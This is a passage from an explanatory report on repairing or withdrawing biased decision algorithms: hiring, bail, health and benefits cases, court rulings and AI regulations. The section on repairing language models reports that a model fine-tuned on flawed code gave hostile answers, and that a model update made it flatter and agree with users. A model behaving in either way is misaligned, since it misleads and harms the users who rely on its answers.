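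Better courses might do more. Hagiwara, Duffy and colleagues reviewed 77 studies in *The nature and validity of implicit bias training for health care providers* (2024) and found that about two-thirds of the courses didn't specify whether they addressed prejudice or stereotyping. Still, an organisation that plans to withdraw a biased model and send its staff on a course has little reason to expect the course to make their decisions fairer.

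### Changing how people decide

People's working procedures may be easier to change than their attitudes. Glaser argues for giving police officers fewer chances to act on bias. Suppose officers frisk 40% of Black pedestrians and 25% of white pedestrians who pose the same risk. If the department requires stronger grounds for a frisk and frisks fall by half in both groups, the gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to 7.5, even if no officer becomes less biased. The downside depends on how many weapons officers would have found in the frisks they no longer make.

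Employers can make human interviewers more accurate by having them ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers by the same rules. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that scores from these structured interviews have a correlation of 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews.

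Surgical safety checklists have had mixed results. When Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced one at eight hospitals around the world, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients. When 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists, David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found that deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance. Ontario's hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent, and their staff may have ticked the boxes without changing much else. Getting thousands of people to follow a procedure properly is much harder than sending it to a hundred hospitals.

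Quick feedback can help a great deal. Volunteers in the experiment by Lin and colleagues predicted violent crime much more accurately when they learned the answer after each case. But courts and employers can't give their staff such complete feedback because of the selective labels problem. An organisation could also give more cases to its best decision-makers, such as the minority of bail judges who beat the algorithm, if it has enough records to identify them.

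Guidelines can move a problem elsewhere. American sentencing guidelines were introduced in the 1970s partly to make judges more consistent. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that they may have shifted discretion to prosecutors, who decide which charges to bring and what plea bargains to offer. Since 90 to 95% of convictions come from plea bargains, more consistent judges might make little difference to defendants.

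Rules that people follow can contain the same mistake as the health algorithm. Nearly every American emergency department uses the Emergency Severity Index to decide who sees a doctor first. It combines a nurse's judgment of urgency with a forecast of how many resources the patient will use. The playbook says that at one large medical centre, the index was much better at catching critical conditions in white patients than in Black patients. Training the centre's nurses to apply the index more consistently might not help, because the index itself gives weight to the wrong thing.

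An employer that compares a repaired model with recruiters who conduct unstructured interviews gives the model an unfair advantage, because the employer could improve the recruiters' process too.

### When a repair causes a new problem

Changing a model can help one group while harming another. If the health programme has 100 places and the share going to Black patients rises from 14% to 27%, 13 other patients lose their places. They are probably healthier than the patients who replace them, so the change is reasonable, but some would have benefited from the programme.

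A repair that works for one model can make another worse. Ludwig and Mullainathan imagine a city where half of all arrests of minority residents are false, but no white residents are falsely arrested. A model given each defendant's race can learn that an arrest is weaker evidence against a minority defendant, while a model without that information has to treat every arrest alike. American law may prevent a court from using race this way, because it is designed to stop people from discriminating and takes little account of how algorithms work.

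By contrast, Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* cites research finding that adding information about marginalised groups to formulas that predict health spending can reinforce existing inequities. Suppose two groups are equally sick, but patients in one cost $10,000 a year and patients in the other cost $8,000 because they struggle to get appointments. A formula that doesn't include group membership may allow about $9,000 for each patient. A formula that does include it will allow only $8,000 for each patient in the group that already gets too little care.

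The two examples differ in where the error lies. In the arrest example, one of the model's inputs is biased, and information about race helps correct it. In the spending example, the outcome the model predicts is biased, so information about the group helps the model copy the bias more exactly. Applying a standard fix without finding the cause could therefore do harm.

Leaving out information can also help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the health algorithm and shows that the choice of inputs matters as well as the target. Suppose patients who live near a hospital visit it more often but are no sicker. A model trained to predict cost will give them higher scores if their location is an input. Without that input, the model will predict cost less accurately but may be better at finding the sickest patients. An auditor who judged the change by how well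 the model predicted cost would reject it.

### Repairing language models

An employer can try to correct a language model by adding a sentence to its instructions, which is far quicker than retraining staff. But the instruction that Karvonen and Marks tested on hiring decisions stopped working under realistic conditions. Altering the model's internal calculations to remove information about race and gender worked better. It usually brought the gap in interview rates below 1 percentage point, and always below 2.5. An employer that uses a closed model over the internet can't make this change and must rely on instructions or on the supplier.

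Retraining a model can have side effects on behaviour unrelated to the task. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code. The result shows why it isn't enough to test only the behaviour one meant to change, although the researchers weren't trying to repair the model. Researchers at OpenAI later found that they could reverse this kind of damage with a few hundred harmless examples, which would take very little effort compared with bias training for people.

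Suppliers also change models without being asked. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably more likely to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its standard tests and user trials had looked good, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days after the update.

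This episode supports both sides of the argument. One company accidentally changed the behaviour of a product with hundreds of millions of users, then largely undid the change within days. No organisation could make its staff worse or better so quickly. For a bank or employer using such a model, a repair may last only until the next update. Updates can also bring improvements. Bo and colleagues, for example, found that newer models made better bets on humans and algorithms. Customers can often keep using one version, but only until the supplier retires it.

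### Access and incentives

Ludwig and Mullainathan call algorithms "fragile" because a few bad design choices can ruin them. They blame weak incentives for many of those choices. Vendors usually know more about a tool than the courts that buy it, and few tools get a proper evaluation before use. In 2021, American regulators made drug companies run trials before selling a medicine but had no similar requirement for these algorithms.

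A buyer may also be unable to repair a model because, as the playbook notes, the vendor may not let customers retrain it on a different outcome. The playbook recommends retraining first, then alternatives such as collecting new data, and suspending the algorithm only if these fail. That order makes sense for an organisation that controls its model. But the playbook doesn't tell organisations to check how well the fallback process works before suspending an algorithm, so an organisation could follow every step and end up making worse decisions.

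A model can also get worse without anyone changing it, for example when hospitals buy new scanners or their patients change. A threshold may start to flag far more people, as happened with sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic. The playbook therefore recommends regular audits. Staff can sometimes adapt to such changes without being told to, as underwriters seem to have done when pandemic relief distorted credit scores.

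New York City's bail tool shows that repairing a model can be effective but take many years. The city used the old version from 2003 until November 2019, although it showed signs of treating racial groups differently at the same level of risk. That version recommended releasing 32% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants. The new version, which Ludwig and Mullainathan's colleagues helped build, recommended releasing 83.9% of Black defendants and 83.5% of white defendants. Part of the change came from a new threshold, which the city chose by estimating how many more people it could release without more of them missing court.

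However, judges made the final decisions, and they released white defendants at a rate 3 percentage points higher than Black defendants. The city had almost eliminated the gap in the tool's recommendations, but to close the gap in releases, it would also have had to change what its judges did.

### When to repair the model and when to go back to people

Repairing a model is most promising when an organisation knows what the model should predict, has data on that outcome, and can change the model or make its supplier do so. The organisation also has to test the new version on current cases, including cases from groups the repair wasn't meant to help. An algorithm being easy to fix in theory is of little use if the supplier refuses access or nobody can say what a good decision would look like.

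How long a repair takes also matters. Suppose a flawed model makes 120 errors a month, the staff who would replace it make 100, and a repaired model would make 70. The table shows total errors over a year for different repair times.

| Plan | Repair takes 4 months | Repair takes 9 months | Repair never works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the flawed model until the repair is ready | 1,040 | 1,290 | 1,440 |
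| Use staff until the repair is ready | 960 | 1,110 | 1,200 |
| Use staff permanently | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

The best plan here is to have staff do the work while the model is repaired, but that requires enough trained people who can take over at once and move to other work afterwards. If the organisation can't arrange this, it has to choose between keeping the flawed model during the repair and giving it up for good. Keeping it leads to fewer errors over the year only if the repair takes less than about seven months. Structured decision procedures could also change the answer. If they cut the staff's errors to 80 a month, the repaired model would make only 10 fewer errors a month, which might not justify the cost of auditing and maintaining it.

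A slow repair does less harm if the flawed model already makes fewer errors than the staff, as in the earlier hiring example. But if the staff make fewer errors, an organisation that keeps using the model should set a deadline for repairing it and hand the decisions to the staff if the deadline is missed. Otherwise it could spend years, as New York did, using a model that everyone agrees would be easy to fix.

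## When should a system be withdrawn even if it makes fewer errors than people?

Adding up errors per month, as in the repair example, counts every wrong decision as equally bad. It leaves out whether the errors keep hitting the same people, whether those people can get them corrected, and whether anyone should be making the decision at all. Any of these concerns might justify withdrawing a model that is more accurate than the staff who would take over, but the interests of the people those staff would misjudge also count.

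### One model at ten employers

Correlated errors are the same mistake repeated wherever organisations use the same model. Suppose 1,000 suitable people each apply to the same ten employers.

| Who screens | Suitable people each employer rejects | Wrong rejections in total | People whom all ten reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters who err independently | 500 | 5,000 | 1 |
| Recruiters who share a prejudice | 500 | 5,000 | 60 |
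| The same model everywhere | 200 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Ten equally accurate models that err independently | 200 | 2,000 | 0 |

In the first row, an applicant has a 50% chance of rejection at each employer, so the chance of rejection by all ten is 0.5^10, or about 1 in 1,000. The shared model makes far fewer mistakes, but they all affect the same 200 people.

Recruiters' errors can also be correlated. In the second row, they all dislike something about 100 of the applicants, such as a long gap in their CVs, and reject them 95% of the time. They reject everyone else 45% of the time. The total number of errors is the same as before, but about 60 people now get ten rejections.

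If one employer drops the shared model and goes back to independent recruiters, it will wrongly reject 500 people instead of 200. But it will accept about half of the 200 whom the other nine employers reject, so the number of people rejected by every employer will fall to about 100. The employer will make more errors, and most of the benefit will go to applicants. Switching to a different model would be better for both if it was just as accurate and its errors were independent of the first model's. The employer would still wrongly reject only 200 people, and only 40 would be rejected by every employer.

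The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman call widely shared systems "algorithmic leviathans". They object to the exclusion these systems can cause even when the people affected don't share a race or gender, and they have proposed banning any single company's algorithm from dominating hiring or lending.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for correlated rejections in the records of pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants on how they play online games. The data cover about 4 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. On average, the models recommended against 41.8% of applications, which probably meant rejection. If every job had that rate and the rejections were independent, fewer than 0.02% of people who applied for ten jobs would be recommended for none of them. The actual figure was 4%, though only 522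 people applied for exactly ten jobs.

One cause of the repeated rejections is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone for most of a year. The company could fix that by letting people play again. Some of the repeated rejections may also be deserved, because independent recruiters would keep rejecting a weak applicant too, and Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were.

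They compared their results with the experiment by Kline and colleagues, in which large employers' responses to invented applicants looked independent. But those applicants were designed to be equally appealing, so the comparison can't show how independently employers would treat real people, whose appeal varies. Independence also didn't guarantee the invented applicants a reply. Among 124 sets of ten applications, each treated as coming from one person, 3.2% got no reply from any employer. That is close to the 4% at pymetrics, although getting a reply is harder than passing a first screen.

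Averages can also hide harm to groups. Across all jobs, the pymetrics models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones. That gap passes the usual American test, which a group fails if its selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. But when the researchers examined each job separately, about 11% of jobs failed the test for Black applicants.

The best reply to the worry about correlated errors is that the number of jobs may be fixed. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will miss out, whether employers use one ranking or ninety. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that people low on a shared ranking aren't necessarily rejected everywhere, because employers move down the list as rivals hire the people at the top. They also doubt that the same people would be jobless year after year, since a decent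 model would respond to new qualifications and experience. This reply is less convincing for loans or bail, where an organisation can turn down everyone who scores below a threshold.

Hedden and Raghavan take another objection more seriously, which is that a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse decisions overall when employers share it. In a theoretical model that Raghavan published with Jon Kleinberg in 2021, two employers each hire one person, using either their own method or a more accurate shared algorithm. Each does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both use it, the people they hire can be worse on average than if both had used their own methods, because two independent assessments contain more information than one. Combining many models into a single ranking could solve this, but it may not be practical.

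So correlated errors are a good reason to avoid relying on one model, and a weaker reason to go back to people.

### Reasons and appeals

A person who knows why an organisation turned them down can point out errors in their file. Narayanan considers the lack of safeguards like this a root cause of harm from automated decisions, especially when governments use flawed data to accuse people of welfare fraud.

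Appeals can make a less accurate process better overall. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 100 people, who can't appeal. Staff wrongly reject 150 people, of whom 90 appeal and 60 win. That leaves 90 uncorrected errors, compared with the model's 100. An organisation that compares only first decisions would wrongly choose the model. However, the people who don't appeal may be those with the least time or help, so an appeals process can reduce the total number of uncorrected errors while leaving the worst-off with most of those that remain.

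Human decisions are often hard to challenge too. Employers rarely tell applicants why they didn't get an interview, and the lender Earnest allegedly didn't routinely record why its underwriters had made exceptions. Replacing a system with people like these wouldn't give anyone a better explanation. An algorithm's decision can even be easier to correct, since staff can fix the mistaken entry and run the model again.

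An organisation can add an appeals process to a model, so the lack of one is usually a reason to fix the system rather than withdraw it. Narayanan notes that organisations resist adding one because it requires staff, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive. If the model is cheaper than people only because nobody can appeal, the cost comparison is unfair.

The person who hears the appeal must also be willing to disagree with the model. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi cite an experiment in which the warnings about COMPAS that Wisconsin's Supreme Court requires had no significant effect on participants' decisions. In practice, judges have been much more willing to override scores, but often to defendants' disadvantage. The case for withdrawal is strongest when nobody can explain the model's decisions, or when its owner refuses to, because then even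 a conscientious reviewer has little basis for evaluating them.

### When the purpose is wrong

Suppose police want to identify everyone who attended a lawful protest. Officers with photographs recognise 5% of the crowd, and face-recognition software recognises 90%. A protester might want the police to stop using the software precisely because it makes far fewer errors.

In less extreme cases, people disagree about whether the purpose is wrong. Narayanan describes research by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people whether they would rather be the victim of various crimes or spend various lengths of time in jail. People considered even short stays in jail very harmful. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that detention is justified only if a defendant poses an extremely high risk of serious crime, and that no existing risk score can identify such defendants.

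If they are right, courts are jailing too many people before trial, and switching off the score would help only if judges then released more defendants. The police example is different because officers couldn't identify most of a large crowd without the software, so withdrawing it would largely end the practice. An objection to a system's purpose is therefore a much better reason to withdraw the system when people couldn't pursue that purpose without it.

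Narayanan argues that automated hiring demeans applicants by making them perform for a machine, and that employers mostly do this to people in low-paid jobs. That complaint is reasonable when the test is a game with no clear connection to the work. But in the Philippine experiment on job interviews, most applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer, so many evidently don't find a human one more respectful.

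### What a prediction leaves out

Solove and Matsumi criticise what they call the "Awful Human Argument", that machines should decide because people do it so badly. They think machines and people do different things. A prediction that someone will reoffend can be right or wrong, but a prison sentence has no correct length, because the length depends on how much weight one gives to punishment, mercy and public safety.

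Young defendants are more likely to reoffend, so risk scores tend to be higher for them. Judges may still sentence them more leniently because they consider young people less to blame. Narayanan cites Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's research for this explanation of why judges override scores. A researcher who counted only reoffending would record this leniency as poor judgement.

Solove and Matsumi also defend some inconsistency. They argue that a biased model applies its bias to everyone, while a person's bias may vary from case to case and do less harm. This is the same argument as the one about ten employers, and it also fails when people share a prejudice. Inconsistency also harms people, such as the defendant who happens to come before the harshest judge.

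The 2024 complaint that algorithms favour facts that are easy to count is less convincing now that language models can read letters and interview notes. But a model's ability to read a plea for mercy doesn't settle how much mercy the law should show, or who has the authority to decide.

People may not be free to use such judgement either. Narayanan recounts how a Facebook moderator saw a photograph of a Black child in a white family, captioned "a home is not a home without a pet". She thought the post was plainly racist but couldn't persuade her manager to remove it, apparently because no rule covered the combination of picture and caption. An organisation that replaces a model with staff who have to follow a checklist will regain very little of what Solove and Matsumi want to protect.

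Narayanan would judge the whole institution, including its goals, its rules and the staff who apply them. In Kentucky, for example, risk scores increased release more for white defendants than for Black defendants. Stevenson found that this was mainly because judges in mostly white rural counties responded more strongly to the scores, which an audit of the formula wouldn't have shown. Within the same county, release rose by similar amounts for both groups.

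A model's predictions may also not be worth their cost to the institution as a whole. Suppose a city has $1 million for grants of $1,000. A model that costs $200,000 leaves enough for 800 grants, of which 90%, or 720, reach the neediest people. Staff who follow a simple rule at no extra cost can make 1,000 grants, of which 75%, or 750, reach them. The city should drop the model even though it is more accurate.

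### The claims of people whom the fallback harms

Suppose a court drops an accurate risk score because defendants can't understand it, and judges then jail 50 more people who would have come to court. Those 50 can reasonably ask why other defendants' interest in an explanation outweighed their freedom. The court can answer better if it gives them something useful in return, such as a proper hearing with a lawyer. If they get a five-minute hearing and no reasons, they have lost their freedom without the protection that was supposed to justify the loss.

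Whether accuracy or explanation matters more depends on the decision. A patient with sepsis mostly wants someone to notice in time, and would probably accept an alert that nobody can fully explain. Someone the state accuses of fraud needs to see the evidence, even if the system is usually right. In both cases, an organisation can't weigh accuracy against explanation properly until it knows how much worse the human process would be.

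### Home care in Arkansas

Courts have struck down several government systems on grounds like these, mostly without comparing error rates. Before 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of help at home some disabled people got through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state then gave the decision to an algorithm called RUGs, which sorted people into groups by diagnosis and needs. Johnson and colleagues describe one recipient who asked the state to stop using the algorithm and return to human assessment.

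Seven recipients sued, saying the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The size of the cut doesn't prove that the algorithm was less accurate than the nurses, who might have been too generous, but the recipients said the remaining hours wouldn't meet their needs. In 2017 the state's supreme court upheld an order that temporarily protected them from cuts.

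In May 2018 a judge barred Arkansas from using the algorithm for anyone because, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the state hadn't given the public adequate notice of the change. A perfectly accurate algorithm would have been barred for the same reason, and the state could have brought back a bad one by following the proper procedure.

The recipients' lawyers, Legal Aid of Arkansas, wanted the nurses to decide again. But a federal official told the state that nurses couldn't use discretion, because the federal government had approved the programme with a formal assessment tool and wouldn't approve a "subjective methodology". Legal Aid replied that the official had been responding to a one-sided letter and that federal rules didn't require an algorithm. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that by June, 870 applications were waiting and 1,360 of the 8,800 people in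 the programme were due for an annual assessment. The state's chief justice later wrote in a dissent that the department hadn't shown it had asked federal officials about other methods.

Winning the first case in Arkansas removed an algorithm but did not secure a fair process for its replacement. In 2019 the state introduced a new system, in which nurses visited people and an algorithm processed their answers. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by people who had fought the first system, says the new one found 30% of those in the programme entirely ineligible, and that many lost their care before they could appeal. This is one side's account, but in December 2022 a federal appeals court let three recipients pursue claims that the state had given them too little notice and too little chance to appeal.

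### Home care in Idaho

Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. In 2016 a federal court held that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights and hence violates due process", as the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* reports. Due process is the constitutional requirement to treat people fairly before taking something from them.

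Accuracy mattered more in this case than in Arkansas. Richard Eppink, a lawyer for the recipients, said in 2017 that the state had thrown out two-thirds of its records because of errors before developing the formula. But the legal question was whether the formula was good enough to justify cutting someone's budget, not whether officials would set better budgets without it.

Idaho's fallback was a budget freeze rather than a person or a new model. The state kept each person's budget at the highest level they had received since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. Suppose two people each had a budget of $50,000, but one now needs $40,000 of care and the other $60,000. The first gets $10,000 too much, and the second gets $10,000 too little unless they prove a health or safety need. A freeze like this protects people from sudden cuts and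 puts much of the cost of uncertainty on the state, but it works less well the longer it lasts.

In a settlement that the court approved in January 2017, Idaho agreed to develop a new budget tool. It planned to introduce one in June 2022, but the recipients' lawyers raised new objections that spring (Idaho Legislature, 2026). One dispute was over the manual for the assessment the state wanted to use, which the publisher didn't let recipients see. In 2023 a judge ruled that Idaho had to disclose the manual to people who asked for it in an appeal, or find another vendor (Lutz, 2023, *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*).

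In 2024 the court appointed an official to speed things up. In 2026 the legislature voted to cut payments to care providers by $21.8 million, taking back part of the raises it had approved in 2022. News From The States reports that some lawmakers said those raises were partly meant to support the new budget tool, which never came into use. One provider warned that the cuts could force some providers to close, which would make a protected budget less useful if nobody was available to provide the care.

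### The Dutch fraud-detection ruling

In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. SyRI was separate from the childcare benefits scandal that led the Dutch government to resign in 2021.

The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But it ruled that the law violated the right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, because SyRI wasn't transparent enough. The government wouldn't reveal how the risk model worked and didn't automatically tell people that the system had flagged them. People therefore couldn't challenge the result, and neither they nor the court could check it.

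The same secrecy prevented outsiders from finding out whether SyRI was better than ordinary fraud investigations. When the government withholds the evidence, it makes little sense to demand that critics prove ordinary investigations are better before a court can act.

The government didn't appeal, and it stopped using SyRI. Dutch authorities kept looking for fraud in other ways, sometimes with their own algorithms. One later attempt, Amsterdam's Smart Check, was much more open.

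### What official rules require

Most rules on AI say more about when to stop using a system than about what should replace it.

| Rule | Stopping | Comparison with the existing process |
|---|---|---|
| US budget office memorandum, 2025 | Required if a high-impact system lacks the minimum safeguards, unless an official waives them | No requirement to measure how well staff would do |
| EU AI Act | Required for banned uses and for high-risk systems that pose an unacceptable risk | Silent |
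| Canada's directive on automated decisions | No general rule on when to stop | Asks about alternatives, but not for error rates |
| NIST framework | Recommended when risks are unacceptable | Recommended |

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, covers "high-impact" AI, such as systems that largely determine decisions about people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems, assess their impact, monitor them and, where appropriate, give people a human review and a chance to appeal. They had a year to comply and must stop using systems that don't. An agency can waive a safeguard if meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, so it could justify a waiver by arguing that the fallback would be worse. But the Department of Veterans Affairs, for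 example, could also comply by switching off a claims tool without checking whether its staff could handle the claims without it.

The EU AI Act bans some uses however accurate the system is, such as predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It classes many systems used in hiring, credit and public benefits as high-risk, and organisations must suspend their use of a high-risk system if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The definition of risk refers to what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose. A hospital might therefore argue that it should consider whether the alternative is worse, but the Act doesn't require anyone to measure that. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December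 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

The impact questionnaire in Canada's directive for federal departments asks whether a department has considered non-automated alternatives and what would happen if it didn't use the system. Those are good questions, but a department can answer them without testing its staff. The directive also requires explanations, information about how to challenge a decision, and back-up plans for high-impact systems. A back-up plan for a brief computer failure may not work for a permanent withdrawal, which could require many more trained staff.

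The 2023 framework from NIST, the American standards agency, comes closest to asking for the comparison. It says that managing the risks of AI that replaces or assists people requires some baseline for comparison, though this is difficult because people and AI do tasks differently. It also advises organisations to consider alternatives that don't use AI, and to retire systems in a way that doesn't increase risk, but following the framework is voluntary.
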